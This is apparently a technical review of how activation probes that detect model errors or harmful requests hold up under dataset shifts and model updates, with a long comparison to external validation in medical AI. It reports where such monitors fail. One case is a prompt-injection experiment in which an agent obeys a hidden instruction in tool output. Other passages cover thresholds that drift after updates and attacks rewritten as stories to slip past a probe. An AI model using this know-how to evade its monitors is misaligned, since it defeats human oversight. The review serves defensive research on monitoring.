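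They then fitted one correction curve to labelled data from all ten languages, but this lowered the error only to 0.099. A single curve can't do much if a score of 0.6 means different things in Chinese and Swahili. Poor calibration also mattered when they used such probes to choose which of eight model configurations should answer each problem. With the uncorrected English probes, 80.8% of the answers were right, compared with 85.9% when the strongest configuration answered every problem. The correction raised the probes' result to 85.0%. It didn't change the order of any one model's scores, but it helped because choosing between models requires their scores to be on the same scale.

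In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) rewrote medical exam questions and proposed answers in the style of a patient, a clinical note and casual online writing. Probes trained on textbook style lost about 0.10 AUROC on average. Yet for one model, the best threshold on the predicted probability that an answer was correct ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. These thresholds are rough estimates because each style had only 200 test items. A changed error rate can't explain the results, since half the answers in every test set were wrong. The average calibration error was 0.341, and Platt scaling, which uses labelled answers to fit a new logistic curve from scores to probabilities, reduced it to 0.135.

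*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), an extreme case, uses a probe to predict whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On an external benchmark, the probe's accuracy was 13.8% at the old threshold and 86.8% at one chosen with labels from the new data. This improvement may be less impressive than it looks, because the two figures add up to nearly 100%, as they would if the old threshold put nearly every case in the rarer class and the new one put nearly every case in the more common class.

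The same paper explains why two common corrections that need no labels would not have helped. The first estimates the new base rate from the share of cases the probe flags, but that share depends on the faulty threshold. The second, temperature scaling, divides every total by the same positive number, which makes the probabilities more or less extreme but never moves one across 0.5.

### A change in the model

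Even with identical weights, a model's activations can vary slightly between runs. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the result, and the order can depend on how many requests a server processes together (the batch size). *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three models while varying the batch size and numerical precision.

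This variation is mostly harmless. For probes that read the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed between runs. After the model began to write, at most 0.15% of verdicts changed where the two runs had produced the same tokens, but 12.9% changed where the text had diverged. The changes went equally in both directions and AUROC barely moved, so there was little effect on the operating point. For an error probe, some changed verdicts would be correct, because two different texts can contain different answers.

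Changing the model's weights is riskier. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two models and kept the probes fixed while the models went through 12 kinds of update, which gave 2,520 combinations of model, probe and update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, caused such a drop in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning a quantised model did so in 54%.

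Duan also measured recall (the true-positive rate) at a 1% false-positive rate:

| What the probe detects | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −0.100 |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −0.117 |
| Private information | −0.089 | −0.067 |
| Requests the model should refuse | −0.005 | −0.033 |

The probe for high-stakes situations seems almost unaffected when measured by AUROC, but it has the largest loss of recall. The recall figures assume a threshold chosen to give a 1% false-positive rate on the updated model, so they don't show what happens if someone keeps the old threshold. They are also rough, because each test set has at most about 150 negative examples, and 1% of that is one or two examples.

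### Sixteen updates with a frozen threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured exactly that. Their probes flag harmful prompts, and they set each threshold so that the probe flagged about 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later public version and changed nothing else. They tested 16 updates, two of them on a second dataset, for 18 cases in all. Three of them show the range of results:

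| Update | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 1.01% → 15.12% | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | about 1% → under 0.1% | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last post-training step | about 1% → about 1% | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, so a check based on Duan's AUROC criteria would have passed all 18.

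In the first row, the probe also caught twice as many harmful prompts, but if 5% of prompts were harmful, its precision would still fall from 67% to 22%. The second row is more dangerous because the probe misses most of the harmful prompts, and an overseer could easily take the drop in alarms as good news.

Eight of the ten increases came from nine cases, nearly all of them updates from a base model to its chat version. In the other nine cases, nearly all updates to models that had already had some post-training, only three rates doubled or halved. Later updates may be safer, but Shire and Kim gave the chat models in the first nine cases plain text without their usual chat format, which could also explain the difference.

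Most of the damage came from changes in the average and spread of the scores. Shire and Kim took the harmless prompts' scores from before each update, then shifted and rescaled them to match the average and standard deviation after it. Across 63 comparisons at several layers, this reproduced the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 91% of cases. Among the 22 comparisons where the rate had changed substantially, it was that accurate in 77%, compared with 41% when only the average was shifted. The constant shift in the first table is a useful simplification, but real updates also change the spread of the scores.

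It is unclear why AUROC fell so much more often in Duan's benchmark. Fine-tuning with LoRA lowered the median AUROC by 0.037 there and by about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's LoRA experiments. One possible reason is that Duan pooled six layers, while Shire and Kim's main results use the best layer for each model. Shire and Kim found drops of up to 0.106 at other layers. The studies also differ in their models, data and choice of tokens.

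### Resetting the threshold

To correct the threshold, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold to the score that 1% of them reached. In all nine cases of the first group, the false-positive rate on other harmless prompts returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The true-positive rate does not necessarily recover. For the Mistral update in the first row, it was 40% before the update and 35% after the reset.

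The same stored prompts can show whether the threshold needs to be reset. Across all layers tested in the first group, a rule based on how many prompts reached the old threshold detected 94% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged 11% of the other cases. A rule based on AUROC detected only 2%.

Repairing a probe's ranking does not ensure that its alarms meet the target false-positive rate. Duan's preferred repair, realignment, runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones. By a standard based on AUROC, which measures ranking, it repaired all 111 damaged cases that needed it. When Shire and Kim tried two versions of realignment, one missed the target false-positive rate by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and the other did so in 13.

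Another method, which needs no stored prompts, is to set the threshold so that the probe flags the same share of live traffic as before. This works only if the share of harmful prompts stays the same. When Shire and Kim raised that share from 1% to 5%, detection fell to between 21% and 23% on one of their datasets. An error probe would have this problem after almost any update, since most updates are meant to change the error rate.

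### Does this happen to error probes?

The mechanism behind Shire and Kim's results applies to error probes. An error probe also compares a weighted sum of activations with a fixed threshold, so a change in the activations can shift its scores in the same way. But the size of the shift could be quite different for a probe with another target.

*Rankings Survive, Scales Drift* (Shire and Kim, 2026) provides a more direct test, using probes that predict errors in models that answer questions about images. It found that post-training mostly shifts all the scores together, so the ranking survives but the probabilities become unreliable. Re-centring the scores on unlabelled inputs helps when the shift is the same for every answer. The paper also shows that no correction based on unlabelled scores alone can work for every update. If scores rise after an update, the model may be making more mistakes,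 or the same mistakes may be getting higher scores.

Resetting the threshold is also harder for an error probe. A harmless prompt stays harmless when the model is updated, but the updated model may answer a stored question differently. An overseer therefore has to collect new answers, find out which are correct, and set the threshold using the correct ones. This takes little work if the questions have reference answers, and a lot if people have to judge each one. The correct answers may also come from harder questions than before. If the probe responds to difficulty, its false-positive rate can then rise even if each question would still get the same score.

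A probe whose calibration drifts may still be better than the alternatives. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), an unchanged correctness probe was better calibrated on unfamiliar data than a confidence score based on the model's token probabilities. That is a reason to prefer the probe, although the token-based score had also become less reliable.

### Alarms for agents

An agent works through many steps, and each one gives a probe another chance to raise a false alarm. If the chance is *p* at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* steps is:

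1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5% false-positive rate per step, an agent that does nothing wrong in ten steps has a 40% chance of triggering an alarm. Over 20 steps, the chance is 64%. To keep the rate for a ten-step task at 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.5%. Steps in the same task often resemble one another, which can make the true chance of a false alarm lower than these figures, but test results for single steps don't show by how much.

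Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still fail as an alarm. In one experiment, a tool's output contained a hidden instruction from an attacker. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a probe predicted in which attempts it would obey the instruction, with an AUROC of 0.922. Gao set the threshold so that safe attempts would trigger an alarm in at most 5% of cases, but the probe then caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. For two other monitors, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. Gao deliberately made the test severe by counting ten attempts as one case, so these rates would not apply to an agent that tries each task once.

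A probe can fail this way without any shift in its scores. Suppose six of 100 safe cases score above every unsafe case, and the other 94 score below every unsafe case. The AUROC is 0.94, but any threshold that flags at most five safe cases catches no unsafe ones. The six cases make up only 6% of the comparisons behind the AUROC, but they largely determine where a strict threshold falls.

Setting a strict threshold also takes many independent safe cases. The safest threshold that still allows alarms is the highest score among the safe cases in a calibration set. If the true false-positive rate at some threshold is 5%, the chance that *m* independent safe cases all fall below it is 0.95ᵐ, which first drops below 5% at *m* = 59. An overseer therefore needs at least 59 independent safe cases to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is no more than 5%, and 299 for a limit of 1%. Several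 attempts at the same task don't count as independent cases. In another of Gao's experiments, the probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao's procedure set no threshold because 23 independent safe cases were too few even for a 10% limit.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) takes a similar approach with probes that predict when a robot will fail. Its procedure set no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the false-positive rate requested. When it did set one, the guarantee covered only tasks like those in the calibration data, so an overseer would need new labelled cases for a new kind of task.

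## Which training choices improve transfer

Resetting a probe's threshold doesn't help if the probe no longer ranks right and wrong answers correctly. To keep the ranking accurate, researchers have changed the probe's training data, input features and training objective. Several of these changes improve results on new datasets, often by only a few hundredths of AUROC, and each has failed in at least one case.

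### Training on many datasets

A probe trained on one dataset can use any clue that correlates with errors in that dataset. If it is trained on 40 datasets, a clue that works in only one of them helps little, so training should favour signals that many of them share.

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes for Llama 2 7B on 41 datasets. They tested the probes on eight other datasets, which covered three kinds of task absent from the training data: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion.

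| Method | Average accuracy on the eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on TruthfulQA alone | 54% |
| Probes trained on 41 datasets | 69–70% |
| Asking the model if the answer is correct | 65% |
| Whole model fine-tuned on the 41 datasets | 78% |

The TruthfulQA probe scored 82% on its own dataset. The variety of training datasets mattered much more than the number of examples from each, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The result was less impressive on the larger Llama 2 13B, where the best probe scored 74% and the model's own judgment scored 73%.

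A probe can succeed on its training tasks by adding up unrelated detectors, so success on new tasks is better evidence of a shared signal. But that signal may not be error. The model wrote none of the answers itself. The wrong ones were multiple-choice options, random substitutions, or text written by a GPT model, so the training and test sets may share the style of errors that a language model makes up. When the fine-tuned model also trained on examples from the test datasets, it correctly classified 99% of one set of news summaries and 96% of another. A model of this size seems unlikely to check facts that well, so it probably relies on some simpler feature of the wrong summaries.

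Azizian and colleagues used models' own answers and saw performance drop when they trained on six tasks and tested on a seventh. Six datasets may be too few. In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) ran a smaller experiment, also with models' own answers, that included 12 cases in which a probe was trained on two datasets and tested on a third. The joint probe had a higher AUROC than the better of the two single-dataset probes in seven cases, by at most 0.019, and a lower one in five, by up to 0.036. Training on both datasets therefore mostly protects against choosing the worse dataset to train on.

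### How much one kind of example covers another

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) studied when a new kind of example is worth the cost of adding it. The study used probes for three targets: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each target had four to six kinds of conversation. For instruction-following, one kind contained unjustified refusals and another contained replies that contradicted a supplied document.

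Checkervarty measured how many examples a probe needs to make half of its eventual improvement. When the training examples were of the same kind as the test, the typical number was small for all three targets, between 7 and 17. The targets differed in how well other kinds of example could stand in. *R* is the number of mixed examples that do the work of one example of the tested kind, and *T* is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. A simple formula links them:

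R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

Here *K* is the number of kinds. If probes transfer perfectly, *T* is 1 and so is *R*. If they transfer at chance, *T* is 0.5 and *R* equals *K*, so every kind needs its own examples. These are the medians for real conversations, with *R* also calculated from the formula:

| Target | K | T | R measured | R from formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 4 | 0.87 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
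| Harmful reply | 4 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Reply follows instruction | 6 | 0.59 | 4.7 | 5.1 |

The medians agree better than the individual cases do. In individual cases, the formula was within a factor of two for 12 of 14 test sets and, on conversations written by language models, for 8 of 13.

When coverage is poor, more data can't make up for a missing kind of example. With real conversations, training on all the other kinds gave 95% of the full improvement for high-stakes situations but only 51% for instruction-following. For all three targets, the average difference between positive and negative examples pointed in nearly orthogonal directions from one kind to another, even for the target where transfer was almost complete. This is another reason not to predict transfer from angles alone.

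There are only three targets here, and none of them is error. But many of the transfers between unrelated tasks described earlier had AUROCs near 0.55. With six tasks and AUROCs at that level, the formula would give an *R* of 5.5, so an error probe would need examples from nearly every task it has to cover. An overseer can measure *T* before deployment from the training data alone, if someone has labelled each example by kind.

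### Keeping the error rate from becoming a clue

Pooling datasets can also do harm. When Zech and colleagues made pneumonia much more common in one of two pooled hospitals, scores on data from those hospitals rose, while scores on data from elsewhere tended to fall. Researchers who supply the answers, as Liu and colleagues did, can set the error rate in each dataset. When the model generates the answers, error rates will differ between datasets, and a probe can score higher by recognising which dataset an answer came from.

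The obvious remedy is to discard answers until the error rates match. Suppose two datasets of 1,000 answers each have error rates of 60% and 20%. Keeping 400 right and 400 wrong answers from the first and 200 of each from the second makes both rates 50% but discards 800 of the 2,000 answers.

Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) compared this remedy with several others in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*. Their confounder was the direction the X-rays passed through the chest. In the Stanford training images, pneumonia was about twice as common in one view (3.9%) as in the other (2.1%), and this ratio may differ at other hospitals.

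Their own method adds a second network, called an adversary, which sees only the pneumonia score and tries to guess the view. The two networks train in turn. The adversary learns to guess better, and then the classifier adjusts its weights to reduce:

loss = (error in predicting the diagnosis) − (adversary's error in predicting the view)

The minus sign rewards the classifier for scores that tell the adversary nothing. The method needs no data from the new hospital, but someone has to name the confounder and record it for each training image. The researchers tested every method on images from a second hospital system:

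| Method | Internal AUROC | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversary | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| View given to the classifier as an input | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Images discarded until rates match | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Images reweighted | 0.685 | 0.648 |

The adversary had the best external score, but anyone choosing by the internal test would have rejected it. Discarding images did worse than ordinary training even on the external test, probably because it removed more than a third of the training data. These scores are averages of three runs with one external dataset, so the methods could rank differently on other datasets.

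The adversary can also test a finished classifier. Image networks could identify both the view and the patient's sex almost perfectly from a radiograph. An adversary given only the ordinary classifier's pneumonia score could recover the view but not the sex, which had almost no relation to pneumonia in these data, so the classifier was probably using the view and ignoring the sex. A probe researcher could check whether an adversary can predict which dataset an answer came from using only the probe's score.

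Even a perfect error probe will give higher average scores on a dataset with more errors, so its scores reveal something about the dataset. This check should therefore compare scores among right answers only, or among wrong answers only.

Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, built this correction into training. One of their networks diagnosed HIV from brain scans. The patients were older than the healthy volunteers, so a network could diagnose more accurately by detecting age. But HIV may itself speed up brain ageing, so removing all information about age could also remove some signs of the disease. They therefore trained their adversary to predict age from the healthy volunteers' scans alone.

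On a subset matched for age, balanced accuracy rose from 68.4% with ordinary training to 74.2% with the new training. The ordinary network recognised 36% of the younger patients in that subset, and the new one recognised 63%. The test used a single collection of scans, so it doesn't show how either network would do at another hospital.

Whether an adversary helps can depend on which group it is trained on. In a second experiment, the network predicted an adolescent's sex from a brain scan, and the confounder was how far puberty had advanced. Ordinary training gave a balanced accuracy of 87.3% on a matched subset. Accuracy rose to 88.5% with an adversary trained on boys, but fell to 84.3% with one trained on girls and 83.3% with one trained on everyone.

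For an error probe, the natural group to apply the adversary to is the right answers. If the adversary can't predict which dataset a right answer came from, right answers would have similar scores in every training dataset, so one threshold would give similar false-positive rates in all of them. That would ease the threshold problem as well as the confounding. The medical results are encouraging, but they can't show that this would work on activations or help on a dataset the probe has never seen.

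### Fewer and simpler features

A raw activation contains thousands of numbers, many of which describe the subject and format of the text. A probe trained on a short summary of the activation has fewer irrelevant details to rely on. Srey and colleagues compared 19 kinds of feature on seven datasets covering short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

Simple linear probes on raw activations, or on attention (how much weight the model gives to each earlier token), were hard to beat within a dataset. Their lead shrank considerably on new datasets, especially those of a different type. Some compressed features kept more of their performance, including the ten highest probabilities in the model's output and internal variance, which summarises how spread out the internal states are. Larger probes, which can learn more complicated patterns, improved results within a dataset for some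 of the weaker features but generally made transfer worse.

If the features that transfer best are output probabilities, part of the improvement comes from relying less on the activations, which is a little disappointing. Orgad and colleagues had already found that a transferred probe rarely beats a simple score based on the logits.

Srey and colleagues also tested the probes on longer text. Three models wrote passages on 500 subjects, including people, cities, films and inventions. One language model then split the text into claims, and another labelled each claim. For Qwen3-8B, probes trained on compressed features from the seven short benchmarks were among the best methods on average. For Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, scores that need no training were often as good or better. Performance was close to chance for several combinations of feature and subject.

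Labelling some answers from the new dataset may be a simpler remedy. In the same study, 128 to 256 labelled answers gave a probe most of its internal performance. Labelling that many is practical for many uses, but not for questions whose answers nobody can check.

Ha and Vo kept the activations as probe inputs and added four or five numbers describing the model's output, such as the average surprise of its tokens and the entropy of its choices (how evenly it spreads probability among them). Their probe was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They tested it on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

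The extra numbers raised accuracy in 33 of 36 transfers, including those from two datasets at once. Among the 24 transfers from a single dataset, AUROC rose by an average of 0.047 for short answers and 0.016 for multiple choice. The largest gain was for a Llama probe transferred from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, to TriviaQA. Its AUROC rose from 0.669 to 0.782, close to the 0.796 of a probe trained on TriviaQA.

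All three failures involved SWAG, a set of questions about what happens next in a scene. The Llama probe trained on SWAG gave the output features less weight than some of the activations, so the output features could do little to help. Keeping only the 300 activation values most closely related to the label was meant to prevent this, but it didn't reliably increase the benefit of the output features.

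These comparisons use activations alone as the baseline, so they don't show how much the activations contribute once the output features are included. Calibration error also rose in 19 of the 24 single-dataset transfers, an increase the paper treats as negligible. In the SQuAD-to-TriviaQA transfer, it nearly doubled, from 0.082 to 0.154. The probe would still need a new threshold, despite its better ranking.

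### Measuring activations against fixed examples

Another way to shorten an activation is to describe it by its similarity to a fixed set of examples. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, call these examples anchors. They run each anchor through the model once and store its activation. For a new input with activation *h*, they calculate the angle to each anchor *a*:

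angle(h, a) = arccos(h·a / (‖h‖ ‖a‖))

With 300 anchors, the probe receives 300 angles instead of thousands of activation numbers. For example, an activation of (3, 4) makes angles of 53° and 37° with the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If another model stores the same information with the two numbers swapped, its activation is (4, 3) and its anchors are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the angles don't change. This is why the researchers could also move a probe from one model to another, even when the models' activations differ in length.

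Some researchers join the activations from all layers into one vector before measuring angles, so that they don't have to choose a layer. One set of probes predicted whether a model's final answer to a mathematics problem would be right, using the average of the activations over the first 128 tokens of its solution. These probes were trained on problems from MATH, a set of competition questions.

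| Probe | MATH (internal) | GSM8K (external) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.779 | 0.630 |
| Probe on angles to anchors | 0.818 | 0.753 |

These results are averages over several models, and each probe was tested on the same model it was trained on. The gain of 0.123 on GSM8K is among the largest for any remedy here, but some of it may come from the extra layers, because the anchored probe used all layers and the ordinary probe read only one. Both datasets contain mathematics problems, so a probe that recognises hard problems would do well on both.

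The anchored probes also did better in every transfer between sets of multiple-choice questions, by up to 0.131, but they predicted which option was correct, not whether the model would choose it. For unsafe replies, the anchors made almost no difference on average (0.779 against 0.783). When the researchers moved from a curated dataset to real conversations, the new inputs lay farther from the anchors and transfer was weaker, so anchors chosen from one dataset may describe another poorly.

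Changing the model as well as the dataset lowered the GSM8K score only to 0.705. But on MATH itself, probes from other models were almost useless for GPT-OSS-20B, scoring 0.524. A probe trained on that model reached about 0.785, so the model did contain an error signal that the other probes failed to detect.

### Finding the part of an activation that controls the verdict

The remedies so far look for features that accompany errors in many settings. Causal localisation instead looks for the part of an activation that the model uses to reach its verdict, in the hope that this part will keep its meaning on new data. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) applied this method to models that judge their own code.

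They first asked the model whether a program it had written was correct, and it answered yes or no. The probe's task was to predict whether this verdict was right. They built it in four steps:

1. Collect programs that the model judged correctly, some good and some faulty.
2. Take two of them, a base and a source. While the model is judging the base, replace a small part of its activation with the same part from the source, then let the model finish.
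3. Adjust which part to replace until the model usually gives the source's verdict instead of the base's.
4. Fit a logistic regression that reads only this part of the activation and predicts yes or no.

The replaced part is a subspace, a small set of directions in the activation. If the columns of the matrix *R* are those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the swap is:

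h_new = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Suppose the activations are (−2, 5) for the base and (3, 1) for the source, and the subspace is the first number. Replacing the base's first number with the source's gives (3, 5). If the model's answer then changes from no to yes, the first number controls the verdict. Campos and colleagues used six directions, so their final probe takes six numbers as input. The probe's score is the distance of its predicted probability from one half. A probability of 0.95 for yes gives a score of 0.45, which suggests a reliable verdict, while 0.55 gives only 0.05.

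They trained on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested on another of these languages, using different problems. They also tested transfer between LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithm puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use existing software libraries. The AUROCs were:

| Method | New language, Qwen3-Coder-30B | New language, gpt-oss-20b | Puzzles to practical tasks, Qwen3-Coder | Practical tasks to puzzles, Qwen3-Coder |
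|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its verdict | 0.643 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.669 |
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| Probe on the six directions | 0.728 | 0.646 | 0.485 | 0.695 |

For Qwen3-Coder, when the language changed, the new probe still scored about 0.09 higher than the model's confidence and 0.04 higher than the best non-causal method for each pair of languages. Random sets of six directions scored between 0.48 and 0.61, so the gain didn't come simply from using fewer numbers. For gpt-oss, the ordinary probe was slightly better. In transfer between the two benchmarks, no method consistently predicted the reliability of verdicts for either model.

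A subspace can control a verdict without indicating whether the verdict is wrong. In some layers of gpt-oss, the swap produced the intended answer more than 90% of the time, yet a probe on those directions transferred no better than one on random directions. The scoring rule also makes confident but wrong verdicts look reliable, because it measures how clearly the activation indicates yes or no.

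Most of the advantage for Qwen3-Coder came from identifying problems where the model judges programs badly. When Campos and colleagues compared right and wrong verdicts on programs for the same problem, all the trained methods scored about 0.62 after a change of language.

Probes trained to predict whether the program itself was correct transferred better, even between benchmarks. For Qwen3-Coder, scores on practical tasks were 0.58 to 0.66 after training on puzzles, compared with 0.59 to 0.69 after training on practical tasks. But the causal methods no longer had an advantage over the others, and much of the probes' performance again came from recognising hard problems. After a change of language, the pooled AUROCs for both models were between 0.67 and 0.81, while comparisons within a problem gave only 0.58 to 0.64.

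### Designing for a known change in the input

Sometimes a developer knows in advance how the inputs will differ from the training data. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect cyberattack requests, but Gemini also accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, so an attacker can hide a harmful request among many pages of harmless code.

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens fails on long prompts when the harmless tokens far outnumber the harmful ones. Suppose ten harmful tokens each score 5 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the average is 2. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it is −0.94, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score would give 5 in both cases, but a long harmless prompt is much more likely than a short one to contain a high-scoring token by chance.

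The researchers compromise by taking a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and using the highest of these averages. A window needs several suspicious tokens to score high, but tokens elsewhere in the prompt can't lower its average.

| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
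| Average weighted by learned attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Same attention probe, using highest scores | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Training on long prompts worked slightly better than the window probe but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The window probe is considerably larger than a linear probe, so it is an exception to the advice to keep probes simple. Extra complexity can help when it addresses a change the designer has foreseen. It helped less with other changes, and the window probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories to avoid detection.

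These results concern harmful requests, but an error probe that averages over long reasoning could have the same problem if the signal from a single false step is brief. A probe applied only to the final answer would avoid this dilution, but it would work only if some sign of the mistake were still present there.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model. They used the probe's result when its score was clearly high or low, and sent the remaining prompts, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either one alone, although the uncertainty was large enough that another test might rank them differently. For an error probe, this arrangement would help only with mistakes that receive an uncertain score, because a new kind of error that the probe clearly scores as correct would never be sent to the second model.

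## What external validation has shown in medicine

Training with Janizek and colleagues' adversary looked worse than ordinary training until they tested both on images from another hospital system. Medical researchers have run hundreds of such tests, which they call external validation. The results show how often good internal performance holds up elsewhere and how much weight a single external result deserves. Strictly, external validation means measuring how well a finished, unchanged predictor performs on external data that represent an intended use, but many medical papers apply the term to any test on outside data.

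### A ladder of evidence

Tests of a medical predictor can be roughly ranked, with the higher-ranked tests usually costing more and coming closer to real use.

| Step | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of one dataset | The predictor works on new cases from the same source | Whether it relies on quirks of that source |
| Held-out site | It works at one other hospital | How much results vary between hospitals |
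| Later time period | It still works after some change in patients and practice | Whether the next change will break it |
| New country or population | It works despite larger differences in patients, equipment and care | Whether it works in places nobody tested |
| Prospective use | It works on live cases as they arrive | Whether anyone makes better decisions because of it |
| Trial of its effect on decisions | People decide better with it than without it | Whether they would do so in another workplace |

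The order is approximate. Data from a later year at the same hospital may be an easier test than data from another hospital in the same year, and a predictor that helps doctors in a trial at one hospital can still fail at another.

Even a test on held-out data from the same dataset can be misleading. *Artificial Intelligence and Bioengineering Approaches for Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction* (2026) warns that a random split can put bacterial samples from one patient in both the training and the test data. Splitting by patient prevents this, just as splitting by question keeps a probe from being tested on questions it was trained on. Closely related strains from different patients can still inflate the test results.

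Testing on a later period can reveal slow changes that a random split would not show. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. The data covered 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, but actual deaths had fallen to 2.8%, so the ratio of predicted to actual deaths had grown from about 1.4 to 2.7. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. The overestimate may have grown because better anaesthesia and aftercare made surgeons more willing to operate on risky patients and meant that fewer of those patients died.

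When researchers tested a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, its performance varied widely. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result for one more group would probably fall, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. Actual deaths in a new group could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number predicted. Testing the model in only one of these places could have made it look either good or poor.

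A prospective test uses cases that arrive after the researchers have fixed the predictor. Hospitals often begin in silent mode, running the predictor on live cases, hiding its output from staff and later comparing it with the diagnosis. This also shows whether the data reach the predictor in the right form and on time. It can't show any effect on care, because nobody sees the output, so researchers need a trial to measure that. *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis* (Omarov, 2026) reports that randomised studies of stroke care have begun to test whether automated alerts change how quickly patients receive treatment. An accurate alert could still make no difference if doctors ignore it or already act as fast without it.

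A few projects plan several of these steps in advance. *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children* (2026) is the protocol for a tool in Oman that predicts whether children with diabetes will keep using their glucose monitors. The researchers will test it on a held-out 20% of the data, then on children who enrol at least three months after they finalise the model, and then at two sites in neighbouring countries. The predictions will not affect which children get a monitor until the results from those two sites are satisfactory.

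### How often researchers test externally, and what they find

Few imaging models have reached the later stages of validation. In the systematic review *Radiology artificial intelligence* (RAISE), Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022) examined 535 studies of deep learning in radiology published between 2015 and 2019. Only 169 (31%) included an external test, and 60 of those used public data. Thirteen studies were prospective, and none measured the effect on patients.

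The reviewers could directly compare internal and external results in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and the drop was 10% or less in 78% of the studies.

That average combines several measures, including AUROC, accuracy and a score for how well two outlines overlap. A percentage also understates a fall in AUROC, because a useless classifier still scores 0.5. The median AUROC in the review was about 0.90, so a 6% fall would bring it to about 0.85 and remove about 13.5% of the classifier's advantage over chance. The 77 studies are only one in seven of the total, and Kelly, Judge and colleagues suspect that researchers are less likely to publish poor results.

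*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers only studies with an external test. Of 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) did worse externally. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fall was at least 0.05 for 42 of the 86 (49%) and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). No characteristic of the studies was associated with the size of the fall, so a reader could not have predicted from a study's design which algorithms would perform well externally. The other 16 algorithms did not do worse, but a summary of the review advises caution about external scores that are higher than internal ones, because they may come from leaked training data or unrepresentative test sets. Yu and colleagues also found that external test sets were usually smaller.

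A more recent review is much smaller. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found just six studies from 2022 to 2025 that met their criteria, all of them retrospective. The median fall in AUROC was about 0.03. Four of the studies also gave true-positive and false-positive rates:

| Scan | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | AUROC |
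|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | 88% → 83% | 13% → 9% | 0.91 → 0.90 |
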